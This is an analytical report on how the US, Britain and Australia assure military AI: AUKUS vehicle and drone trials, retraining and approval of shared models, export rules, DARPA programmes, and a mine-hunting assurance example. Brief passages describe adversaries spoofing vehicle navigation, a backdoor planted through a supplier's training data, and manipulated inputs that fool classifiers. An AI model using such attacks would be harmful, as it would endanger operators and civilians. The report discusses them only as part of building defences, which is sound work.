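The Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE) trial grew out of a programme that the United States and Australia began in 2015. In 2016, engineers in Michigan operated a Jeep by satellite at the Woomera range in South Australia. *Using long-distance control, Army tests robotic vehicle along challenging Australian terrain* (Aliotta, 2016) reported two problems. The signal took about a second to cross the world, and delays of only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds make steering by remote control much less effective. At 36 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels 10 metres in a second, so it needs some autonomy. The Jeep's sensors also had trouble detecting ditches early enough for it to stop, though they were good at detecting rocks and trees.

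The AUKUS version ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana training area, also in South Australia. Britain brought two Vikings, and the United States brought a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with a US Army autonomy system, according to Savage's *AUKUS partners trial autonomous systems in Australia*. The vehicles stood in for robotic missile launchers and their supporting vehicles, but carried no weapons. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare and lasers, and interfered with their positioning and timing signals.

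The TORVICE trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to the network, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* mentions "a large number of missions", such as scouting a route, but does not report how many there were, how many failed or which attacks succeeded. No public account describes nations exchanging models, so the trial provides evidence about hardening vehicles but little about sharing AI.

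The partners could report what a vehicle does when it fails, even if they don't name the attacks that worked. Suppose two vehicles each complete 80 of 100 missions under attack. In the other 20, one stops and reports a fault, while the other follows a false satellite signal into a village. They have the same mission completion score, but a commander would be much safer relying on the first.

### Whose evidence still holds after retraining

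The trial reports do not address how much of one nation's evidence about a shared model still applies after another nation has changed the model. For example, if Britain shared the software of its vehicle-labelling drone with Australia and Australia changed it, some of Britain's evidence might no longer apply.

1. **Britain tests version 1.** It misses 20 of 1,000 ambulances in the test images. Britain sends Australia the model, the results and a model card.
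2. **Australia installs it on its own drone.** The new drone has a different camera and computer, so Australia has to test the model again with images from that camera.
3. **Australia retrains it.** Soldiers have met an unfamiliar rocket launcher, and engineers add it to the training data. Version 2 recognises the launcher in all 30 test images. By the rule of three, this shows only that it misses fewer than about one in 10, and even that is optimistic if all the images show the same launcher on the same afternoon.
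4. **Someone repeats the old tests.** Version 2 now misses 100 of the 1,000 ambulances, five times as many as before. Australia can discover this itself only if it has Britain's test images. If those are secret, it has to send version 2 to Britain and wait for the scores.
5. **Each nation decides whether to use version 2.** Australia's approval covers Australian drones. Britain and the United States have to make their own decisions.
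6. **The users report errors.** If version 2 labels an ambulance as a lorry in service, all three nations need to know which of their drones carry it.

Some evidence survives these changes better than the rest.

| Evidence for version 1 | On the Australian drone | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Records of where the training images came from | Still holds | Still holds for the old images; the new ones need their own records |
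| Accuracy on test images | Needs checking with the new camera and computer | Lapses until someone repeats the tests |
| Robustness to manipulated images | Needs checking | Lapses until someone repeats the attacks |
| Trials with analysts | Holds if the display and training are similar | Needs repeating if the model makes different errors |
| Flight limits that separate software enforces | Australia needs evidence for its own drone's limits | Australia's evidence still holds |

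The main advantage claimed for the trials is speed, but obtaining every national approval could take longer than the mission. JSP 936 and Australia's 2026 policy each require the country's own officials to accept a system's risks. Each member state must also conduct its own Article 36 reviews, so Australia cannot carry out Britain's. No public AUKUS document states who approves a model that a partner has retrained.

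Each nation could save time by approving a retraining procedure in advance. A senior officer could allow a new version into use without further approval if it passes the old tests for every type of vehicle and is used only to help an analyst count traffic. A version meant for choosing targets would still need the officer's approval. This would work only if the old tests are available in the field, and the officer would have to accept that some delays will leave soldiers with a model that does not recognise a new launcher.

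Combining data from several nations creates problems before the resulting model is tested. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) lists differences in data quality, labels and model design, and uneven trust between partners. If Australia labels every tracked vehicle "armoured" while Britain separates tanks from carriers, a model trained on both datasets will learn from conflicting labels. In the simplest arrangement the paper describes, each nation decides which partners' data to accept. The accepted data could still contain a backdoor that an enemy planted through a supplier.

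### Trials from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the partners flew drones from all three nations in the same airspace at Project Convergence, a US Army experiment. A joint team retrained the models and loaded them onto the aircraft. According to Dstl's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, the drones allow an operator "to locate, disable and destroy targets", though the strikes in the trial were simulated (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). Dstl also reported "significant improvements" since the Upavon trial but gave no figures.

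Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official in charge of trusted AI, said the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its AI only on American operational data. This is plausible, since a model trained only on images of American training grounds may do badly on Salisbury Plain. It would be easy to check by comparing how models trained with and without the partners' data perform on the same images, but no such comparison has been published.

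Later trials added remote control. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled vehicles near Jervis Bay, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled vehicles off the American coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. In 2025, people in Australia operated a very large underwater vehicle in Britain, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations look ahead to 2026* (2026). These demonstrations show that the links and controls worked in the trials, but they give little evidence of how the vehicles would behave if the link failed.

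At the same 2025 exercise, Talisman Sabre, a crewed Australian P-8A patrol aircraft used jointly developed AI to help find submarines. The team had compared new versions of the algorithms with each other in an American exercise that March, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). That comparison is the right kind of test, but the results are not public. The P-8A's crew stayed in control throughout, so an AI error was less dangerous than it would be on a drone acting alone.

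In March 2026 the partners returned to Salisbury Plain for three weeks. Soldiers launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises, to look for targets in woodland in almost constant rain. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reports that the models got better at spotting targets as people repeatedly identified and confirmed them, but does not say by how much. Participants in the British experiments often accepted a machine's wrong answer. If soldiers did the same here, and their confirmations also served as training labels, the next version of the models could learn to repeat those mistakes.

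The three armies also had to agree in advance on what a swarm may and may not do. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes this as a key part of the experiment but does not give the rules.

The move from trials into service is less certain. In December 2023 the defence ministers announced that the shared AI technologies would enter national programmes in 2024. In August 2024, Dstl still said the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven". No public account of the trials names an uncrewed vehicle in regular service that uses a shared model. In 2026 the ministers announced their first "signature project", payloads and supporting systems for underwater vehicles, to be delivered from 2027, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*.

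### Export rules

The U.S. International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data as well as weapons, so they can prevent AUKUS partners from checking one another's AI. Since September 2024, an exemption has allowed approved organisations in the three countries to exchange many controlled items without a licence. The U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) dropped a proposed exclusion from the exemption for source code, and another for drones' flight-control systems. Both changes help assessors, who may need to see how a program works as well as what it does.

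More than 700 British and Australian organisations had joined by the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). The department estimated that about 18 per cent of licence requests for the two countries still involved excluded technology. Those requests took 16.6 days on average, which is reasonable for a purchase but far too slow for a model that engineers retrain during a mission.

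Three of the remaining limits affect assurance directly:

- Classified equipment for resisting countermeasures such as jamming is still on the exclusion list, along with classified technical data about it, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*. Some of the most useful findings from a trial like TORVICE may therefore need a licence or another exemption.
- Everyone involved in a transfer must be eligible. A university laboratory that has not joined the scheme could not use the exemption to examine a model, however independent and expert it was.
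- Equipment that a partner makes from American technical data under the exemption stays under American re-export rules. Britain might need permission to pass a retrained model to another NATO member.

The United States Studies Centre in Sydney criticised the reforms because Australia and Britain were copying American controls instead of developing a standard with the United States.

In July 2025 Greenroom Robotics, which supplied the navigation software for Austal's converted patrol boat, said Australia had given it one of the first AUKUS exemption licences. The company can now share information with defence contractors in Britain and the United States, and its co-founder expected this to speed up joint trials, according to Marine Link's *Greenroom Robotics Granted AUKUS Exemption for Autonomous Vessel Software* (2025). The licence allows Greenroom to share the software but is not evidence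 that the software avoids collisions.

Australian and American officials agreed in February 2026 to encourage firms to use the exemptions instead of applying for licences by default. The agreement did not change the law, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026). The ministers later promised to shorten the list of excluded technologies.

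### Standards for exchange and for testing

The partners have made more progress on common formats than on common tests. A DSTG scientist credited "common standards" for the rapid exchange of models on Salisbury Plain in 2026, and the British Army's project lead spoke of finding common languages for machines. Britain and the United States agreed that year to set common data standards for counter-drone systems, according to *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards* (Scher, 2026). The underwater project will also use shared standards and control systems, according to *AUKUS Launches First Pillar II Signature Project in Undersea Autonomy* (Inside Unmanned Systems).

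AUKUS has no public standard for how to test a shared model, what score it must reach or which tests to repeat after retraining. The American and British toolbox of 2022 offers a starting point because it already had model cards and a test process. Each card could also list the version number, the source of any new training data and the scores for every vehicle type before and after retraining. Without such a record, common formats create a new risk that a faulty model could quickly reach all three countries' drones.

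## The United States programmes and what passed between them and the allies

The United States has funded technical research on trustworthy autonomy through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), while other parts of the Pentagon have written rules for using autonomous machines. NATO adopted much of the wording of the American principles, and American and allied researchers have shared people, money and software. There is little evidence that British or Australian methods changed American policy. Since 2025 the Trump administration has prioritised fielding AI quickly, and in June 2026 it ordered a rewrite of the main directive on autonomous weapons.

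### Three DARPA programmes

A DARPA programme typically lasts about four years. A manager sets a problem and pays teams from universities and companies to work on it.

The Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues write in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* that it aimed to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems. According to Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, the teams measured whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance.

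These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the vehicle-labelling drone gets 90 of 100 labels right. Without explanations, the analyst accepts 80 of the correct labels and 6 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the analyst accepts 88 and 9. Trust and the number of correct decisions both rise, the latter from 84 to 89. But the analyst now catches only one of the ten errors instead of four, which outweighs the gain if the errors involve ambulances.

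One team in the programme adapted the after-action review, in which soldiers go over an exercise step by step, and had participants use it to review an AI's decisions. These participants found significantly more of the flaws in the AI's reasoning than people who had explanations but not the procedure, and more of the flaws they reported were real. Explanations may therefore be of limited use to operators who have no method for questioning them.

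DARPA launched the Assured Autonomy programme (2017) to seek safety guarantees for vehicles and aircraft that learn. Its most ambitious idea was continual assurance, which means checking the safety argument both before and during the machine's use. York's AMLAS method, by contrast, is mainly for models that stay fixed after training.

A team from Collins Aerospace, Stanford University and two other organisations combined several techniques, which are listed on the Assured Autonomy website. Engineers write a precise contract for each component, and a computer checks that the contracts fit together. For the drone, the contract might guarantee reliable labels only above a certain light level. A monitor measures the light during the flight and withholds the labels when it is too dark. The computer can verify that no other part of the drone relies on labels in the dark, but not that the engineers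 chose the right light level.

The programme's main public products were tools and a research community. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a toolbox for building assurance arguments and a competition for programs that verify neural networks. Such a competition lets researchers compare programs on the same problems under the same time limit, but it does not measure whether the verified networks are safer in service.

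DARPA has continued this work in other programmes. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning combines learned models with explicit rules and logic, according to CSIAC's *How can we build robust, assured, and therefore trustworthy artificial intelligence*. CLARA has a similar aim, and DARPA expects its participants to produce open-source software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

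The third programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), dealt with manipulated inputs. When DARPA (2019) announced it, most defences worked only against attacks their designers had chosen in advance, and GARD was meant to produce defences against a broader range of attacks. Intel (2020), which led a team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described its four-year share as a "multimillion-dollar" effort.

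GARD's most reusable product was Armory, a test environment in which researchers run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test (DARPA, 2021). It uses an existing library of attacks and defences that GARD's researchers helped to improve. Armory makes suppliers' claims easier to check, but only for the attacks in the library.

DARPA planned to wind GARD down in the 2024 fiscal year. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said some of GARD's tools had gone to the Chief Digital and AI Office, the Pentagon's central AI office (DefenseScoop, 2024). No public figure exists for how many attacks these tools have found or stopped in military systems.

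### Principles, guidelines and the weapons directive

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In November 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the forces, turned the principles into questions for its contractors about planning, development and deployment. Before development starts, for example, a team must say how it will measure success, who could be harmed and how users will return to the old system if the new one fails. For the drone, answering the last question would show whether analysts still practise counting by eye. The Chief Digital and AI Office built on these guidelines in its Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023, an online set of assessments and tools that project teams can use at each stage.

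The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) has more force. It replaced a 2012 version and covers autonomous functions in weapons, including those on crewed and remotely operated platforms. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each attack.

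Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Senior officials must approve some types of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Any AI in a weapon must be consistent with the five principles, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

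The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, called its changes "relatively minor" and said the directive did not apply to the science and technology phase. The Pentagon has released little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the senior reviews have ever stopped one.

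### Speed as policy

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions. The order reduced its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support.

Hegseth's AI strategy followed in January 2026, issued by the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Pentagon. It directs that the forces have access to the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove when they slow experiments and fielding, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

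The strategy also redefines "responsible AI" to mean mainly models without ideological "tuning" or suppliers' limits on lawful military use. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

Hegseth has a reasonable case for experimenting in the field, since soldiers may quickly find faults that laboratory tests would miss. Dstl also recognised that using a system too late can do harm. But the strategy calls for officials to track speed, use and effect on missions, without requiring them to count errors. Frequent replacement also makes evidence out of date. If a trial with analysts takes three months and a new model arrives every month, the results will always describe a model that the unit has already replaced.

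President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026) gives assurance more weight. It also calls for faster adoption, but requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Under its demanding definition of robustness, a system must maintain a level of performance even outside its intended conditions. Officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review, though they may keep some of the methods secret.

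The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether that was enough time to analyse the risks and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also thought an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, because a host country might then close its bases to American forces.

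The position in early December 2026 was as follows:

- **Directive 3000.09.** The 2023 version was the latest one in public. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and there was no public sign of a new text.
- **The five principles.** The January strategy neither names nor cancels them, and the 2023 directive still relies on them.
- **The guidelines and toolkit.** There was no public sign that the Pentagon had withdrawn either, but the strategy orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it.
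- **National Security Memorandum-25.** Trump's June memorandum cancelled and replaced this 2024 document from the Biden administration.

Congress requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A later law covers notice of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. In mid-2026 a Senate committee approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons, while its House counterpart left more to the Pentagon. It was uncertain whether the rules would become law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

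The Pentagon is meanwhile planning how to organise its autonomous forces. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo had set deadlines for work on the command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The new command could therefore be formed before the public sees the revised rules for its weapons.

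### How the programmes compare

| Programme | Scale | Timescale | Who leads | Openness | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Agency budget of about US$4 billion a year, for all subjects | About four years per programme | Programme managers, with university and company teams | Many papers and open-source tools | Software, tests and research |
| Trusted Autonomous Systems, Australia | A$50 million federal; A$50 million from Queensland, partly in kind | 2018 to 2024 | Companies | Guidance public; few results from projects | Prototypes and guidance |
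| University of York | £12 million programme | Since 2018 | Academics | Methods free to read | Safety case methods |
| Dstl and the UK Ministry of Defence | Dstl has about 4,800 staff, for all subjects | Guide in 2021, directive public in 2024 | Government scientists and officials | Part 1 of the directive public, Part 2 not | Advice and binding rules |
| NATO STO | About 5,000 people, for all subjects | Up to three years per task group | Experts whom nations lend | Many reports need a login | Studies |
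| AUKUS trials | Three countries; more than 70 people at the first trial | Since 2023 | Defence laboratories and armed forces | Announcements with few figures | Demonstrations and shared models |

The sums are not directly comparable because DARPA's budget also covers subjects such as biology and spacecraft, so comparing outputs is more informative. Another laboratory can download Armory and repeat a test, which is rarely possible with the Australian prototypes or the AUKUS models. But a DARPA programme ends after a few years, and someone else must then maintain its tools and persuade project teams to use them. The British directive, by contrast, names officials who have to apply it.

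### American wording in NATO's principles

The clearest evidence of American influence is in the text of the principles that NATO adopted in October 2021, 20 months after the Pentagon's.

| Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Wording in both |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Equitable | Bias mitigation | "unintended bias" |
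| Traceable | Explainability and traceability | "methodologies" and "sources" |
| Reliable | Reliability | "explicit, well-defined" uses; "testing and assurance" |
| Governable | Governability | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" |

NATO added lawfulness as a separate principle and did not credit the Pentagon in its public summary, but the two texts share so many phrases that coincidence is unlikely. This counts as adoption, although NATO adapted the text and its members had to agree on the result.

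The United States also took its wording directly to other governments in its 2023 political declaration on military AI, which repeats the requirement for "explicit, well-defined uses". Australia endorsed the declaration, as did Britain and many other NATO members. The declaration is not legally binding, and although these governments accepted its wording, their endorsement does not show that they changed how they test weapons.

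A change in American policy does not automatically change the allied texts. NATO still has its version of the 2020 principles, while Hegseth's strategy uses "responsible AI" in a different sense. An American system could therefore meet the new US benchmarks without having the evidence that a NATO ally expects.

### Software, money and people

The Allied IMPACT control system was developed from US Air Force Research Laboratory software. Australia, Britain and Canada added their own components and tested the result, which is stronger evidence of adoption than shared vocabulary would be. There is no public sign that the laboratory changed its software after the Australian ethics study of an imagined successor.

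DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme also funded computer scientists at Imperial College London, who acknowledged its support in papers on verifying neural networks. The funding therefore helped to build expertise in Britain, but it is not evidence that Dstl or the Ministry of Defence used the results.

NASA researchers contributed to NATO's HFM-247 group, and other American teams took part in IST-144 and in the exploratory team behind the six conditions for human control. As members, these researchers could influence the reports, but a report written by several nations rarely shows who contributed which idea.

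### British and Australian work in the United States

York's most visible influence on American research is through Goal Structuring Notation, a general notation that York researchers developed in the 1990s for drawing a safety argument as a diagram of claims and evidence. A Vanderbilt University team in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme used it in its toolchain for learned components. DARPA launched the programme four years before AMLAS appeared in 2021, so AMLAS cannot have inspired it. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has adopted AMLAS or SACE.

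Zoe Stanley-Lockman discussed the Australian method in a 2021 report on allied approaches, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. The method's lead author, Kate Devitt, belonged to NATO's HFM-330 group. Neither fact shows that a US or NATO body has adopted the method's checklist, risk matrix or plan for contractors.

American influence on the Australian work is better documented than the reverse, because Devitt and colleagues compared their five facets with the Pentagon's principles. NATO's lawfulness principle resembles the Australian law facet, but NATO's members had legal obligations to reflect regardless of the Australian example.

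The American toolkit also resembles the Australian tools in that project teams use it to record ethical risks and assign responsibility for them. The Pentagon said it drew on the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, a risk framework from the US standards agency and an engineering standard on ethical design. Two teams that adapt ordinary risk management to AI are likely to produce similar forms.

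A shared source can easily be mistaken for influence. When DARPA introduced GARD in 2019, it gave the example of a stop sign that software misreads as a 45 mile-per-hour speed limit. Dstl's 2021 guide uses a stop sign misread as a limit of 50. DARPA described the example as "commonly cited" at the time, so Dstl could have found it elsewhere.

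## Assuring the algorithm or assuring the whole system around it

Algorithmic assurance bases confidence in a system on measured or proven properties of its software or learned model, while socio-technical assurance bases it on the people, training, rules, organisation and machine together. Most programmes do some of each, but a project that uses its last month for more software tests cannot use that month to train the crew.

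### The case for assuring the algorithm

The argument has three premises:

1. Harm starts with what the software does. A ship hits a mine because a classifier labelled the mine as a rock.
2. Engineers can measure how software behaves, and can sometimes prove it.
3. Only measurements and proofs survive pressure to field a system quickly. A commander in a hurry can shorten a training course but cannot change a test score.

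Money and time should therefore go first to tests and proofs. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is an early statement of this view from the field of formal methods, which uses mathematics to specify and check designs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) goes further and calls for a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification. The world model can leave things out, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification and err on the side of caution. The guarantee holds only to the extent that the world model is right.

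Engineers can measure how an AI model performs when they cannot prove how it will behave. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* that the Pentagon should compare models on shared tasks as a standard part of testing.

The US Department of War's January 2026 strategy counts against the third premise because it lists testing among the "blockers" to fast adoption. Officials can decide not to collect a test score, even if the score would be hard to dispute. A limit built into the software is harder to skip than a test or a training course, although someone with enough authority can still remove it.

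### The case for assuring the whole system

This argument also has three premises:

1. Whether a fault causes harm depends on how people use the machine.
2. No set of tests covers war, because the enemy adapts and conditions change.
3. People and rules must therefore deal with whatever the tests left out.

If safety depends on the whole system around the algorithm, the people and rules need assurance as much as the software does. Participants in an American research workshop agreed that safety depends on context, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that the only way to determine safety is to examine all the components working together in their environment.

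*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. For example, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the new 737 MAX airliner. The airliner's version had important differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. Before the space shuttle Challenger accident, some people at NASA and its contractors already knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold. More tests of the seal would not have helped unless the organisation had acted on the results.

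GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission set up by the Dutch government, supports the second premise. It describes armed forces acting on incomplete information against opponents who look for weaknesses, while secrecy makes it hard to judge what the enemy's technology can do.

*A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, by the Dutch researchers Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, proposes a way to correct mistakes that appear in service. It connects four cycles of review, covering governance, design, development and operation. If the crew of a mine-hunting vessel reported missed mines, for example, developers could retrain the classifier, designers could add a sensor, and officials could change the rules for declaring a channel safe. Heijnen and colleagues note that governance is often reviewed only once.

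### A mine-hunting vessel

Suppose a navy builds an uncrewed vessel that searches for mines with an underwater camera. A classifier labels each object on the seabed as a mine or harmless. In trials with 500 dummy mines, the classifier misses 10 (2 per cent). It misses 8 of the 480 mines in clear water (1.7 per cent), but 2 of the 20 in murky water (10 per cent).

The murky-water figure is very uncertain because missing 2 mines out of 20 is consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true miss rate as high as 28 per cent. To show a miss rate below 2 per cent in murky water, the navy would need the classifier to find about 150 mines there without missing any.

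The two views lead to different conditions for deployment.

| | Assure the algorithm | Assure the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Required before deployment | A maximum miss rate for each level of visibility; enough tests to support it; a monitor that marks murky areas as "not searched" | Trials with real operators on long shifts; a rule that ships stay out of murky areas until someone has checked them again; a named officer who can waive the rule |
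| Likely to catch | The weakness hidden by the 2 per cent average; a classifier that recognises the test site's seabed instead of the mines | Tired operators; a misleading report; confusion over who can declare a channel safe |
| Likely to miss | A commander who takes "98 per cent found" to mean that the channel is safe | A classifier that has learned to recognise the fresh paint on dummy mines |

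The commander's mistake could be serious. If a channel contains 50 mines, a miss rate of 2 per cent suggests that one will remain. If half of the mines are in murky water, the classifier will miss about three on average, assuming the trial rates are correct:

(25 × 0.017) + (25 × 0.10) ≈ 2.9

The fresh paint is a problem for the other approach because even well-trained navy operators will not know that old, weed-covered mines need special attention unless someone has tested the classifier on such mines.

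### What an operator's second look adds

Under either view, a weak classifier might be acceptable if an operator also checked the images. This check helps less if the operator misses the same mines as the classifier.

Suppose the operator, working alone, misses 20 per cent of the mines in murky water. If the two sets of errors are independent, both will miss the same 2 per cent of the mines (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02), so the second look reduces the number missed from 10 in 100 to 2.

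But mines that are hard for a classifier to detect are often hard for a person to detect too. Suppose 80 of every 100 mines are exposed and 20 are half buried. The average miss rates are the same as before, and the errors are independent within each group.

| Mines | Classifier misses | Operator misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 exposed | 2 (2.5 per cent) | 8 (10 per cent) | 80 × 0.025 × 0.10 = 0.2 |
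| 20 half buried | 8 (40 per cent) | 12 (60 per cent) | 20 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 4.8 |
| All 100 | 10 | 20 | 5.0 |

The second look now leaves 5 mines in 100. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula, which they developed for doctors who use software to find cancers in X-rays:

chance that both miss = (machine's miss rate × person's miss rate) + covariance

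The covariance measures how far the same cases are difficult for both. Here it is 0.03, so the chance that both miss is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05.

The calculation assumes that the operator does not see the classifier's label first. An operator who sees the label "harmless" may accept it, as participants in the British experiments often accepted wrong advice. If the operator accepts 8 of the classifier's 10 mistakes, 8 mines remain. The navy could tell operators to judge each image before seeing the label, but Strigini and colleagues doubt that users always follow such a procedure.

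Adding a different kind of sensor may help more than adding a human operator. Suppose an imaging sonar misses 20 per cent of exposed mines and 20 per cent of half-buried ones. It is no more accurate overall than the operator, but only 2 mines in 100 escape both the sonar and the classifier, because burial does not make mines harder for the sonar to detect, as it does for the camera. *SonarLLM* (2026) reports an underwater recognition test in which combining sonar and camera images outperformed the better of the two sensors by 6 percentage points in clear water, 12 in turbid water and 16 in the worst conditions. The combination did not always count objects better than sonar alone, partly because poor camera images could interfere.

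The navy could also divide the work by difficulty. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* used a map of seabed difficulty to split sonar images from real exercises off Belgium between human experts and software. For landmines, *SULAND v2* (2026) found that detectors missed more targets in unfamiliar conditions, and suggested following a fast detector with a more robust one or a human analyst.

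Making the classifier flag more objects would reduce its misses but produce more false alarms. Knocton (2020), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, notes that the many false alarms from mine-detection aids tend to make operators trust and rely on them less. An operator who has learned to ignore alarms may also ignore one triggered by a real mine.

Improving the classifier's average score can also be a waste of effort. In an illustrative calculation by Strigini and colleagues, doctors using the software missed 18.9 per cent of cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to miss the easy cases reduced this only to 18.7 per cent, because the doctors usually found those cancers anyway. The same improvement on the difficult cases reduced it to 17.1 per cent.

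The navy could not learn whether 2 mines would remain or 5 by testing the classifier and the operator separately. It would have to test both on the same mines and sort the results by difficulty. Even then, the trial could overestimate how many mines they would find, because hundreds of dummy mines keep operators alert, whereas almost everything they see on a real search may be rocks.

### Where the cases stand

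The programmes can be arranged by the evidence they depend on most, from properties of the software to people and rules.

| Work | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| NATO studies of machine learning; DARPA's GARD | Test scores, simulated attacks and proofs |
| DARPA's Assured Autonomy | Proofs, plus monitors that run during use |
| York's AMLAS | Data and test results, organised into a safety argument |
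| York's SACE; the British directive, JSP 936 | Tests of the software and the whole machine; in JSP 936, also officials who accept the risk |
| Australian vessel approvals | Operating limits, emergency procedures and supervision from shore |
| British teaming research; NATO's HFM-330 | Trials and design requirements for people working with machines |
| Australia's ethics method | Recorded risks and the people responsible for them |

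The prototypes from Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems centre and the AUKUS trials are hard to classify, because the public accounts describe demonstrations but give little evidence for assuring either the algorithm or the whole system.

America's allies, like the Americans, assure algorithms as well as people and organisations. York's AMLAS method covers training data, model selection and test results in detail. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), also from York, adapts it to reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding with anything.

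The United States has funded work on people as well as software. DARPA's Explainable AI programme measured how explanations affected users. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI included goals for operators' familiarity with the technology and for workforce skills. Blanchard and colleagues criticise the plan for leaving difficult ethical choices to staff who may lack the expertise to make them. They also object that the Defense Innovation Unit asks project teams whether they have clearly defined their tasks but does not explain how to judge the answer. Kroll, who works at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues for assuring the whole system.

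An organisation's approach to assurance depends more on what type of organisation it is than on its country. DARPA pays for new technology, so it mostly produces software and tests. Defence ministries have to decide who may use a system, so they write rules and appoint officials.

### Empty procedures and wrong properties

Critics of the socio-technical approach can say that people may follow a process perfectly without making anything safer. The mine-hunting crew could complete every training course and sign every form, and still miss 5 mines in 100. Kroll and colleagues share part of this worry and warn against "rituals" such as audits and documents that nobody has shown to reduce risk.

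The best reply is to measure whether the process works. The navy could secretly add images of known mines that the classifier had missed, then count how many the operators find. If they find only 3 in 10, the second look is weak, even if the operators' training records are good. This concedes something to the critics, because the human part of the system must then pass a test too. However, no similar test can show whether an officer would resist pressure to open a channel early in a war.

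Algorithmic assurance has the opposite weakness, because engineers can prove or measure the wrong property. A proof about brightness, for example, doesn't cover murk, which also blurs outlines. Kroll and colleagues describe a case in American healthcare where developers trained a model to identify patients who needed extra care, using past medical costs as a measure of need. Black patients tended to have lower costs than white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and the developers missed this even though they had been concerned about bias.

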